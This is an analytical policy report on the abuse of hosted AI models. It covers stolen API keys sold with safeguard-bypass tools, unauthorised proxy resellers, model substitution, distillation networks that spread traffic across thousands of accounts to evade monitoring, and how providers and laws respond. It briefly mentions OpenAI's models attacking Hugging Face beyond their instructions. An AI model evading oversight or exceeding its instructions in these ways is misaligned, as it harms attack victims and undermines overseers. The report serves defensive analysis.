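Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, sued a network of key thieves and resellers. According to TechTarget, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using stolen Azure OpenAI keys.

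Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote software to get around the safeguards. Providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often at several levels of service and price. Members gained access using customer credentials they had collected from public sources. Users mostly made sexual images, including fake intimate images of celebrities.

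Storm-2139 differed from the hacking campaigns in the other cases because its users wanted images, not help with intrusions. But it sold stolen access together with a way past the safeguards, and a hacker could use both. The sellers gave users detailed instructions, so some users may have had no technical skill.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that the defendants' network depended on. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the case to 19 December and the filings' release to 10 January, so Microsoft got the seizure order within about three weeks.

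In response to the seizure, some members of the network speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members. The sender of one email claimed that a single proxy service had more than 3,500 users, but may have had reasons to exaggerate. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

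Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of the company's cases, says the action cut off the group's income. Microsoft also referred the case to the authorities, according to Tech Edition (2025). The summary mentions no arrests or final judgment in this case, but it reports arrests or prison sentences in two others.

The suit worked quickly against the network's website, the part that a US court could reach. A wider deterrent effect is harder to see. By the time Mandiant published its figures, almost two years after the seizure, the trade in stolen access had become more specialised.

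### Resellers that hide their customers

Cloud hosts and some other platforms resell models with the developer's permission. Unauthorised resellers do so without it. Many run proxy networks, which pass customers' requests through accounts the reseller controls, so the developer sees those accounts but not the customers using them.

Many of the resellers' customers want to get around regional restrictions. OpenAI, for example, does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic bars sales in unsupported regions. Chinese users call the proxy services that resell access "transfer stations". Anthropic reports that the operators get this access by opening thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and by using stolen keys.

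Many of the people who buy this access are not criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 unauthorised services, which it calls shadow APIs, and found them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where developers restrict access. Researchers also turn to these services because of high prices and payment difficulties, and the paper does not treat using one as misconduct in itself.

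Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished their paper. If someone uses such a service for an attack, investigators may have nobody to ask for the customer's name.

A reseller's honest customers also make its dishonest ones harder to find, because many people's requests arrive through one account. The same is true of a deployer's app, but a deployer has agreed to the developer's rules and can usually identify a bad user. An unauthorised reseller has already broken those rules and would expose its own business by cooperating with the developer.

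Anthropic reports that criminals buy stolen keys and session tokens from brokers for cyberattacks, and that many of the misuse cases in its September 2026 report relied on Chinese reseller networks. In one of these cases, a scam studio used Claude to run thousands of fake personas on dating apps. The studio used resellers to get and replace accounts in bulk, so it still had others when Anthropic closed one.

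### When the reseller supplies a different model

A customer who buys from an unauthorised reseller may not get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three popular reseller services, which had advertised each endpoint as a particular model. They used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers with answers typical of different models. Eleven endpoints failed this check, and three more differed substantially from the official version.

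Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered about 84% of the questions in a medical test through the official API, but only about 37% through the three resellers. A reseller that charges for an expensive model and runs a cheaper one can keep the difference.

Fingerprinting gives a probability, so a failed test is good evidence of substitution but not proof. The researchers chose the three services partly because they were popular, and they caution against applying the results to the other 14. A service that passed could also have switched models after the test.

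Model substitution can strengthen or weaken safeguards. Compared with the official model, some resellers' endpoints gave less harmful answers, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness. An attacker who pays for a leading model may get a weaker one that is less useful for hacking. But if the substitute is an open-weight model, the developer of the advertised model has no control over what it does.

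Some resellers also steal from their customers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it described as cheap access to Claude. Anthropic found that the group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and used its software to steal their Anthropic login details, which it then sold to other resellers.

In a similar scheme, criminals posed as a discount AI service and persuaded visitors to install malicious software. If a victim or provider cancelled a stolen session, the software could send the thieves the next one. Replacing a stolen key does not help for long if the software is still on the victim's computer.

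### Who keeps the conversations

A reseller can read and save everything its customers send. Anthropic reports that proxy operators often save conversations without users' knowledge and sell them to AI developers, who use them as training data. The Chinese company SenseTime, for example, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations.

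Users who don't buy from a reseller can also have their requests sent to another company's model without their knowledge. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showing them Claude's answers. One customer, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had included working credentials for several major companies, thinking only Moonshot would see them.

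Conversations with coding agents are particularly risky to share because they can contain source code, passwords and details of a company's systems. A saved conversation may therefore help an intruder long after the customer has stopped using the service. Businesses that object to a developer keeping their data for 30 days would have much less protection with an anonymous reseller, which may set no time limit.

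### The same networks supply companies that copy models

Anthropic has found proxy networks carrying requests for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is not a cyberattack, but it uses the same false accounts and stolen keys, so it shows how large these networks can become.

Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. In the largest campaign it measured, people affiliated with Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages and answers with Claude between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts in a day. Another company, Zhipu, moved to less protected models after Fable's cyber safeguards hindered it.

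In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies describe transfer stations as a grey market that lets these companies avoid regional restrictions and safeguards and makes their requests harder to trace. They also judge that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns.

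Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its account needs outside support. The agencies provide some by naming five of the seven companies and describing the same kind of network.

### Credentials that expire sooner

A key that expires quickly is worth less to a thief. If a company replaces its keys every *T* days and someone steals one at a random time, the thief can use it for *T*/2 days on average and *T* days at most. The table applies this to a thief who runs up $100,000 a day in charges, roughly the worst daily rate Mandiant reported. It assumes nobody notices the theft and the thief cannot steal the replacement.

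| Lifetime of the key | Average time a thief can use it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | $1.5 million |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | $350,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | about $2,100 |

Weekly key replacement would have given the ShinyHunters affiliates at most seven days with the single key they used for three weeks. A week is still a long time for attackers who can take over a cloud system in three hours, which supports Anthropic's decision to ban long-lived API keys in its Defense tier. But the ban covers only members of that programme, and most stolen access comes from ordinary customers who accidentally exposed their credentials.

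Expiry also fails to stop a thief who can steal the replacements. The fake AI service collected each new session from its victims' computers, and an intruder inside a company's network may be able to read a new key as soon as the company stores it.

### What customers can do themselves

Customers are best placed to prevent many of these thefts because they decide where to store their keys and which suppliers receive copies. Anthropic advises them to protect AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their most important live systems and to buy access only through authorised channels. GBHackers (2025) recommends scanning code and collaboration tools for exposed keys, giving each key only the permissions it needs, and watching for unusual use or charges.

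Microsoft describes AI agents that look for leaked credentials and recommend removing keys that have gone unused for months. Such keys are easy to give up, and a thief could use one without the owner noticing any change in a working application.

A large bill gives customers a reason to protect their keys, but it doesn't reflect the harm a thief does to other people. The hacktivist's campaign exposed the political opinions of thousands of people who had no connection to the owners of the stolen keys. An attack that uses the model sparingly could do similar damage while adding too little to the bill for the owner to notice.

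Customers also can't fully protect a key they have given to a supplier. The ShinyHunters affiliates took keys from software vendors, and GTG-50020 took them from a company that tested AI systems. A customer can limit the damage by giving each supplier a separate key, so that cancelling one doesn't interrupt everything else.

### Identity checks when something looks wrong

A provider can ask for proof of identity when an account starts to look suspicious, as well as at sign-up. Anthropic does this when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail the check. Most honest customers never have to show their documents, but a reseller with thousands of false identities would find it hard to pass the check for all of them.

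The check is less useful against a stolen key. The provider has to contact the account's owner, who is a real customer and can prove it. If the provider then treats the account as safe, the thief can keep using the key. The provider's request may alert the owner to the theft, but only if the provider explains what made it suspicious.

Criminals can also get around identity checks. In other frauds, GTG-50020 got people to complete a genuine check and then took over their verified sessions. A passed check shows that a real person took part, but that person may be another victim.

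### Finding the network behind the accounts

Banning a reseller's accounts one at a time has little effect if the reseller can open more. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts belong to the same network and tries to identify the organisation behind them, so it can act against all the accounts together.

Monitoring accounts one at a time can miss a large network. Anthropic linked 5,380 fraudulent accounts to Moonshot's forwarding of customer requests. If Moonshot had spread the 300,000 requests evenly among them, each account would have sent about 56 in ten days, or fewer than six a day. An account with that little traffic looks like an occasional user, so a provider has to find the connections between accounts to detect the operation.

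Identifying a network does not always stop it. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the company quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some accounts in these networks carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well, so Anthropic could not assume that all of a network's traffic came from one organisation. Banning a shared network disrupts abusers more, but it is also more likely to cut off people who only wanted a model that is not sold in their country.

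The US agencies recommend watching for accounts that use far more than expected for their subscriptions, or that reach their limits as soon as they open. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to users suspected of copying a model, so that the answers are less useful for training. After a false alarm, honest customers might get worse answers and never learn why, whereas they would notice a refusal and could appeal.

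Third, the agencies recommend that developers, cloud hosts and services that combine several models compare the activity they see, because the accused companies deliberately spread their requests across providers. Doing this could also help with stolen keys. When GTG-50020 broke into the AI company's testing system, it took keys for more than one provider's models, so the first provider to discover the theft could have warned the others before the group used their keys.

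## How developers, cloud hosts and deployers divide the work

Comparing activity across companies helps because the developer, cloud host and deployer each lack some of the information needed to tell an attack from an authorised test. The developer knows the model, the cloud host knows who pays the bill, and the deployer knows its own users, but only the user knows what the work is for.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do | What it usually cannot see |
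|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves, and patterns across the traffic it may store | Train refusals, run classifiers, set conditions for access, suspend customers | Who is using a deployer's app |
| Cloud host | Who holds the account, and sometimes the stored traffic | Keep and review traffic, question the customer, suspend the account | Who is using a deployer's app |
| Deployer | Who its users are and what its product is for | Check users at sign-up, limit what they can ask, ban one person | Whether the same person is attacking through other services |
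| User | The purpose of the work, and whether the target's owner has agreed | Prove their identity and show the owner's permission | How the provider has rated the account |

### How contracts pass duties down

Providers' contracts make each customer responsible for how its users use the service. Anthropic's terms for US government agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft require customers and their users to follow the usage policy when using Claude. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), states that customers are responsible for whatever they and their end users enter into Bedrock and for the models' responses.

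Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require deployers that use Claude through a cloud host to follow the host's policies as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic takes no responsibility for the host's platform.

Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which covers models that Google designates as "Advanced AI", also sets duties for authorised resellers. When they sell to customers who aren't covered by Google's own terms of service, they must put equivalent obligations in those customers' contracts and give Google the right to enforce them directly.

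When a cloud host suspects abuse, it usually asks the account holder first. If the account holder is a deployer, it can look up the user responsible, which the host can't do. AWS writes to the email address on the account and may suspend access if nobody replies, so an honest business that misses the email could lose its service. Google's staff may also contact the customer, and may suspend access if the abuse is severe, repeated or left uncorrected.

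A suspension affects everyone who depends on the account. Anthropic's commercial terms, as archived by ConductAtlas, allow it to suspend a customer for breaking Anthropic's rules, or because a supplier has cut off something Anthropic needs to provide the service. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses in either case. A deployer therefore has a strong financial reason to find abusers before Anthropic does.

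### Two developers and two cloud hosts compared

The table compares how two developers and two cloud hosts handle traffic from their advanced models and what they expect of customers. The hosts' rules vary by model because developers also set conditions for them.

| Company | Traffic it keeps for up to 30 days | Who may review it | What the customer takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, direct | All traffic on its most capable models, unless the customer has an exemption | Anthropic | Keeping users within the usage policy; getting separate approval to serve clients with verified access |
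| OpenAI, direct | API logs, unless the customer has zero retention | OpenAI | Keeping Daybreak within the approved workspace or project, and away from outside users |
| AWS (Bedrock) | All traffic on Claude Fable; only flagged traffic on OpenAI's hosted models | AWS staff for Claude Fable; automated systems for OpenAI's models | Answering for end users' requests and replying to AWS's questions |
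| Google Cloud | All traffic on Claude Fable and Mythos, OpenAI's newest models, and other recent Claude models used with verified access | Google's staff, plus automated tools run by Google and the developer | Accepting the safety addendum for each project |

Google treats one of its own models more leniently. Google Cloud offers a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon and may log its traffic for 30 days. Customers who have signed a Master Agreement, instead of accepting the online terms, are exempt by default from human review of those logs. If the same customers use Claude Mythos on Google Cloud, the safety addendum allows Google's staff to review their traffic. Automated checks run in both cases, but the amount of human oversight seems to depend on the contract and the developer's demands as well as on what the model can do.

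### The dispute over traffic on Bedrock

Many businesses use a cloud host partly to keep their data away from the model's developer. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Traffic from every earlier model had stayed inside AWS. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that AWS had given up its neutrality and was now just passing data through.

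AWS has since taken over the human review that Anthropic requires for the Fable models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the company's own staff carry out the review, and it does not share customers' content with developers.

Even so, in early December Anthropic still limited verified access on Bedrock, saying that Bedrock did not yet support human review of flagged traffic. AWS does review traffic, but only for models whose developers require it, and it lists only the Fable models, whereas verified access covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic may also want to see flagged traffic itself, since members who use Google Cloud's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor AWS says whether the obstacle is the scope of AWS's reviews or Anthropic's own access to the traffic.

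For now, only organisations exempt from data retention can use verified access on Bedrock. Without an exemption, even a company willing to have its traffic stored and reviewed cannot join. Nobody stores the exempt organisations' traffic, so Anthropic presumably relies on having vetted them. It plans to open applications to more Bedrock customers through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that keeps records in the customer's own storage. Until then, AWS customers can apply through Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that supports all three tiers.

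OpenAI offers both tiers of Daybreak on Bedrock, so the limit on Claude results from Anthropic's conditions as well as from what Bedrock can do.

### A security firm that wants to serve clients with Claude

If Anthropic admits a firm that does penetration tests for hospitals to its Red Team tier, for example, the firm can at first use the tier's looser safeguards only for internal work, on its own code, products and infrastructure. Work for clients counts as external use, and the firm needs separate approval for each service or product it offers. If it serves clients without approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

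Whether work is internal or external depends on whom it is for. A researcher who independently looks for flaws under a company's bug bounty is doing internal work, even though the software belongs to someone else. If the researcher does the same search for a client, the work is external.

The hospital firm could offer three kinds of service:

- **Managed service.** The firm's testers use Claude to probe a hospital's network and then write a report. The hospital receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for this.
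- **Constrained product.** The firm sells a scanner that checks a hospital's software every night and lists the flaws. The hospital uses the scanner but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these products only for defensive work, with Defense Access safeguards and data retention turned on.
- **Unconstrained product.** The firm gives hospital staff a chat window in which they can put their own security questions to Claude. Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products like this in early December 2026.

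For either of the first two, the firm must explain how the offering works, name a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility, and accept an addendum for partners. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Until it does, the firm must keep client work in a workspace without verified access. On a Team plan, the firm cannot separate client work from verified access, so it is not allowed to serve clients from that account.

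Under these rules, the firm's testers can use Claude to attack a hospital's network as part of an approved managed service, but the firm cannot sell a product that does this automatically, because Anthropic limits products to Defense Access.

Anthropic does not say why it does not accept unconstrained products, but the reason is probably that it has vetted the firm and not the firm's clients. A client who can write prompts would get the firm's looser safeguards and could try to steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic gave a similar reason for letting customers use Mythos through its own scanning product without prompting the model directly. It could let deployers vet their clients, but it would then depend on their checks.

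Even managed services can be misused, because Anthropic's list of what to prepare covers the firm and its service but not the identity of each client. Someone could pose as a hospital's manager and hire the firm to break into a network they don't control. Only the firm is likely to catch this, by checking who owns the network before it starts. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, advises security providers to specify in their contracts which systems they may test and who can authorise advanced actions, and to keep enough records to review what the model did.

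### OpenAI's rules for partners

OpenAI restricts ordinary Daybreak members to internal use. They may not resell their access, build it into a product or use it in customer-facing work, but they may test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation. It is somewhat unclear whether an ordinary penetration-testing firm may use this access, since it has its clients' permission but is also serving customers. OpenAI directs companies with externally facing work to a separate partner programme.

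That programme began in August with 16 large security companies, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. By September, OpenAI counted more than 35 products and services from its partners.

OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two kinds of partnership, which closely match the two that Anthropic accepts. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the result. In a product integration, the partner builds approved abilities into a product with limited functions and selected outputs. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) adds that the partner's access to the model does not transfer to the customer.

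OpenAI appears more willing than Anthropic to let products use offensive cyber abilities. Its partners can use either Daybreak tier, depending on the work, and the networking company Cisco is testing both in a scanner that checks AI agents and their add-ons for hidden threats. Anthropic lets products use only the most restricted of its three tiers.

Anthropic's process is more predictable for a small firm than OpenAI's, because Anthropic publishes what applicants need and how long a decision should take. OpenAI reviews expressions of interest and contacts the companies it considers a good fit, without promising a place or a timetable. Its safeguards for partners vary with the engagement and can include identity checks, a defined scope for each test, logging and human oversight. OpenAI can therefore match the controls to the work, but a hospital that buys a partner's product can't tell from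 the published rules which controls apply.

### Many users behind one key

Most deployers don't need verified access, and their users get the model with its ordinary safeguards. An attacker among those users can be as hard to find as a thief using a stolen API key. Suppose an app has 10,000 honest users who each send 20 requests a day, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of those requests. An attacker's 20 flags a day would be mixed in with about 2,000 false alarms.

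If the deployer attaches an identifier for each user, the attacker's 20 flags stand out, because an honest user averages one flag every five days. These figures are invented, but they show how much information the developer loses without identifiers. An attacker can respond by opening several accounts in the app, so the deployer also has to make it hard for one person to sign up repeatedly.

Without identifiers, a provider has to judge the app as a whole. Warnings to API customers depend on the amount of violating behaviour across the entire account, according to an Anthropic help page cited in *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*. A large app might therefore get a warning for the combined behaviour of many users, while a small app with a single serious attacker might not.

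### Routing services and coding tools

A routing service gives customers access to models from several developers through one account and one connection. A lawful service has permission to relay this traffic, unlike the resellers that hide their customers to evade the rules. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) groups aggregation platforms, gateways and resellers as intermediaries because they all relay traffic between a deployer and a provider.

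The gateway to a hosted model typically checks the caller's credentials, limits the rate of requests, applies content rules and bills for use. A routing service can do the same before passing a request on. None of these checks establishes that the customer has permission to test a particular network. Unlike any single developer, the routing service can see when a customer divides a task among several companies' models. But if it doesn't pass on customer identifiers, each developer sees the routing service as one very large customer.

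Customers also have to trust the service not to substitute a different model, as some unauthorised resellers do. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted models. About 44% concerned whether a model behaves as it should, while only 13% concerned accountability, availability and cost, or whether the customer gets the service it paid for. The true imbalance may be larger, because the review included only a sample of the many studies of model behaviour.

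Companies that sell coding tools are deployers too, and some review their users' work. According to ConductAtlas (2026), AWS now warns users in the terms of Kiro, its coding tool, that people may review their prompts and outputs for abuse if they select certain models. Other companies emphasise how little the developer will see. In Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Cognition, which sells coding agents, welcomed the fact that customers' data and identities would "never leave our side". That protects customers' privacy but means Anthropic will depend on Cognition to connect a suspicious pattern to a person.

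Anthropic avoids this dependence for users who want verified access. Someone who uses Claude through a participating third-party platform gets an enrolment link from the platform, then proves their identity to Anthropic and links the two accounts. Defense and Red Team Access are both available this way. The user remains the platform's customer, and Anthropic knows who has the looser safeguards. Users who don't apply are no easier to identify.

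### Who is best placed to act

Developers and cloud hosts can argue that they should lead because they see traffic across many apps. A deployer that bans an attacker cannot know whether the attacker is continuing through other apps, and few deployers could build a classifier as good as the developer's. Anthropic's planned system will analyse a rolling window of each customer's traffic for signs of offensive hacking and stolen credentials.

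The opposing argument is that traffic rarely shows whether a system's owner has agreed to a test. A bank's security team can find out by checking its schedule or calling the employee involved. Anthropic consulted customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, about Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Many said their own staff had to do the reviewing.

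That system combines the two approaches. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

The deployer of a small app is less able than a bank to investigate misuse, because it may have no security team and may know its users only by their email addresses. It may also be reluctant to investigate paying customers. In such cases the developer needs to be able to act without waiting for the deployer, and ideally without shutting down the whole app. If each user had a random but stable identifier, the developer could block one person's requests without learning who that person is.

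## What the law asks of each party

Contracts determine which company has to act against an abusive user, but they bind only the companies and customers that accept them. The victim of an intrusion usually isn't party to any of these contracts, so has to rely on criminal law, regulation and the law of negligence.

### The attacker

Most countries make it a crime to break into a computer without permission, whatever tool the intruder uses. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates a similar offence. Neither law has an exception for people who use an AI agent to carry out the break-in. The operators of GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude for most of its tactical work, still chose the targets and approved the break-ins.

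An attacker who uses a stolen API key may commit an offence against the provider as well as the target. Microsoft relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when it sued the Storm-2139 network.

Intent is harder to prove when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Nobody at OpenAI asked its models to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that any person meant to break in.

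Criminal law does little for most victims, because many attackers are anonymous, live abroad or work for a state, and few could pay for the damage. The developer, the cloud host and the deployer are easier to find and usually have more money.

### What the EU requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the developer, which it calls the provider. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, its developer must:

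- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these rules
- protect the model and the computers that run it against cyberattack.

The Act leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it or show in another way that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed.

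Cyber offence is one of four risks that the Code's signatories must always analyse for a systemic-risk model. The Code defines it as enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and their safeguards must withstand attempts to evade them. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving vetted users access first. Developers already do all of these, so the Code mainly lets a regulator check existing practice.

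Signatories must send a first report within two days if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the model's involvement, which may never happen if the developer stores no traffic.

### Which EU rules are in force

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever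 is higher.

| EU rules | Who must comply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Developers | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI, and labelling deepfakes | Businesses that build or use AI products | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | Businesses that build or use them | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
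| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Businesses that build or use them | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler represents AI developers and had found the office very cooperative before August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

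The office may struggle to check the answers. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. The attack happened in July, when the reporting duty already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

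### What the EU requires further down the chain

Under the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, while a business that builds a help desk or a coding tool on a hosted model counts as the provider of that product. The business must tell users they are dealing with an AI, but unless the product falls into a high-risk category, the Act gives it no specific duty to look for hackers among its users. Ansari cites the legal scholar Kontosis, who argues that the Act leaves responsibility for harm after deployment largely unresolved. The Act has no separate category for cloud hosts.

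The developer must give the business documentation on what the model can and cannot do. If the documentation is inadequate, the business can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel.

A business that changes the model itself can take on the developer's duties. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the change would have to take more than 10²⁵, which few businesses will ever reach. The threshold is only indicative, but it excludes some dangerous changes that take little computing power, such as the small amount of further training that can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

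Writing prompts, adding tools and building agent software can make a model much better at hacking without further training. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Big Sleep, in which Google DeepMind combined a model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep was the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day vulnerability.

Ansari identifies a related gap in rules based on training compute. A model that answers in one pass might need 10²⁶ training operations to reach some level of ability. Another might reach the same level with only 10²⁴ by trying each problem many times, and so fall below the EU's threshold.

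### State laws in the United States

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to a draft federal act, counted three state laws for frontier developers in June. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents (normally within 15 days), and protect whistleblowers. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

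These laws are poorly suited to most cyber misuse. SB 53 deals with "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002's operators approved each break-in, so their campaign probably wouldn't have met the definition, however much damage it did.

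California chose disclosure over detailed technical rules, and other governments have made similar choices. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Outsiders can then see what a developer has promised, and investigators can later compare the promise with what happened.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

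The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies whose practices are unfair or deceptive, and it doesn't need a new AI law to do so. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The inquiry had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change the design of its models.

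A deception case would depend on what the companies had told customers. If a company advertised a safeguard that it knew did not work, the FTC could act even if nobody had jailbroken the model. In an unfairness case, the FTC would have to prove a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by any benefits.

The FTC has won a comparable argument before. After hackers repeatedly broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers, the agency treated the company's poor security as an unfair practice. Wyndham objected that it was the victim of criminals, but in 2015 a federal appeals court rejected that objection and let the case go ahead. The precedent would only partly help the FTC against an AI company, because Wyndham's guests had entrusted it with their data, while the victim of an AI-aided attack may have no dealings with the model's developer.

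### The limit on GPT-5.6 Sol

The US government has also influenced access to hosted models through requests. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). According to a report cited in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

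OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default. It said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first American frontier model that the government cleared in this way.

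The request had no stated legal force, unlike the export controls that had taken Claude Fable 5 offline two weeks earlier. With that example so recent, OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse. A developer can't easily challenge such a request in court, and outsiders can't tell what standard the model had to meet.

Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint in an August letter, quoted in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office. They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns but criticised "opaque, case-by-case restrictions". They asked which standards and legal powers the administration was using, and whether the uncertainty would push customers towards Chinese models.

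A White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

### Three proposals in Congress

According to Hashim and colleagues, Congress was considering three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI in early December 2026, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

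| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
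| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Meeting federal safety standards |

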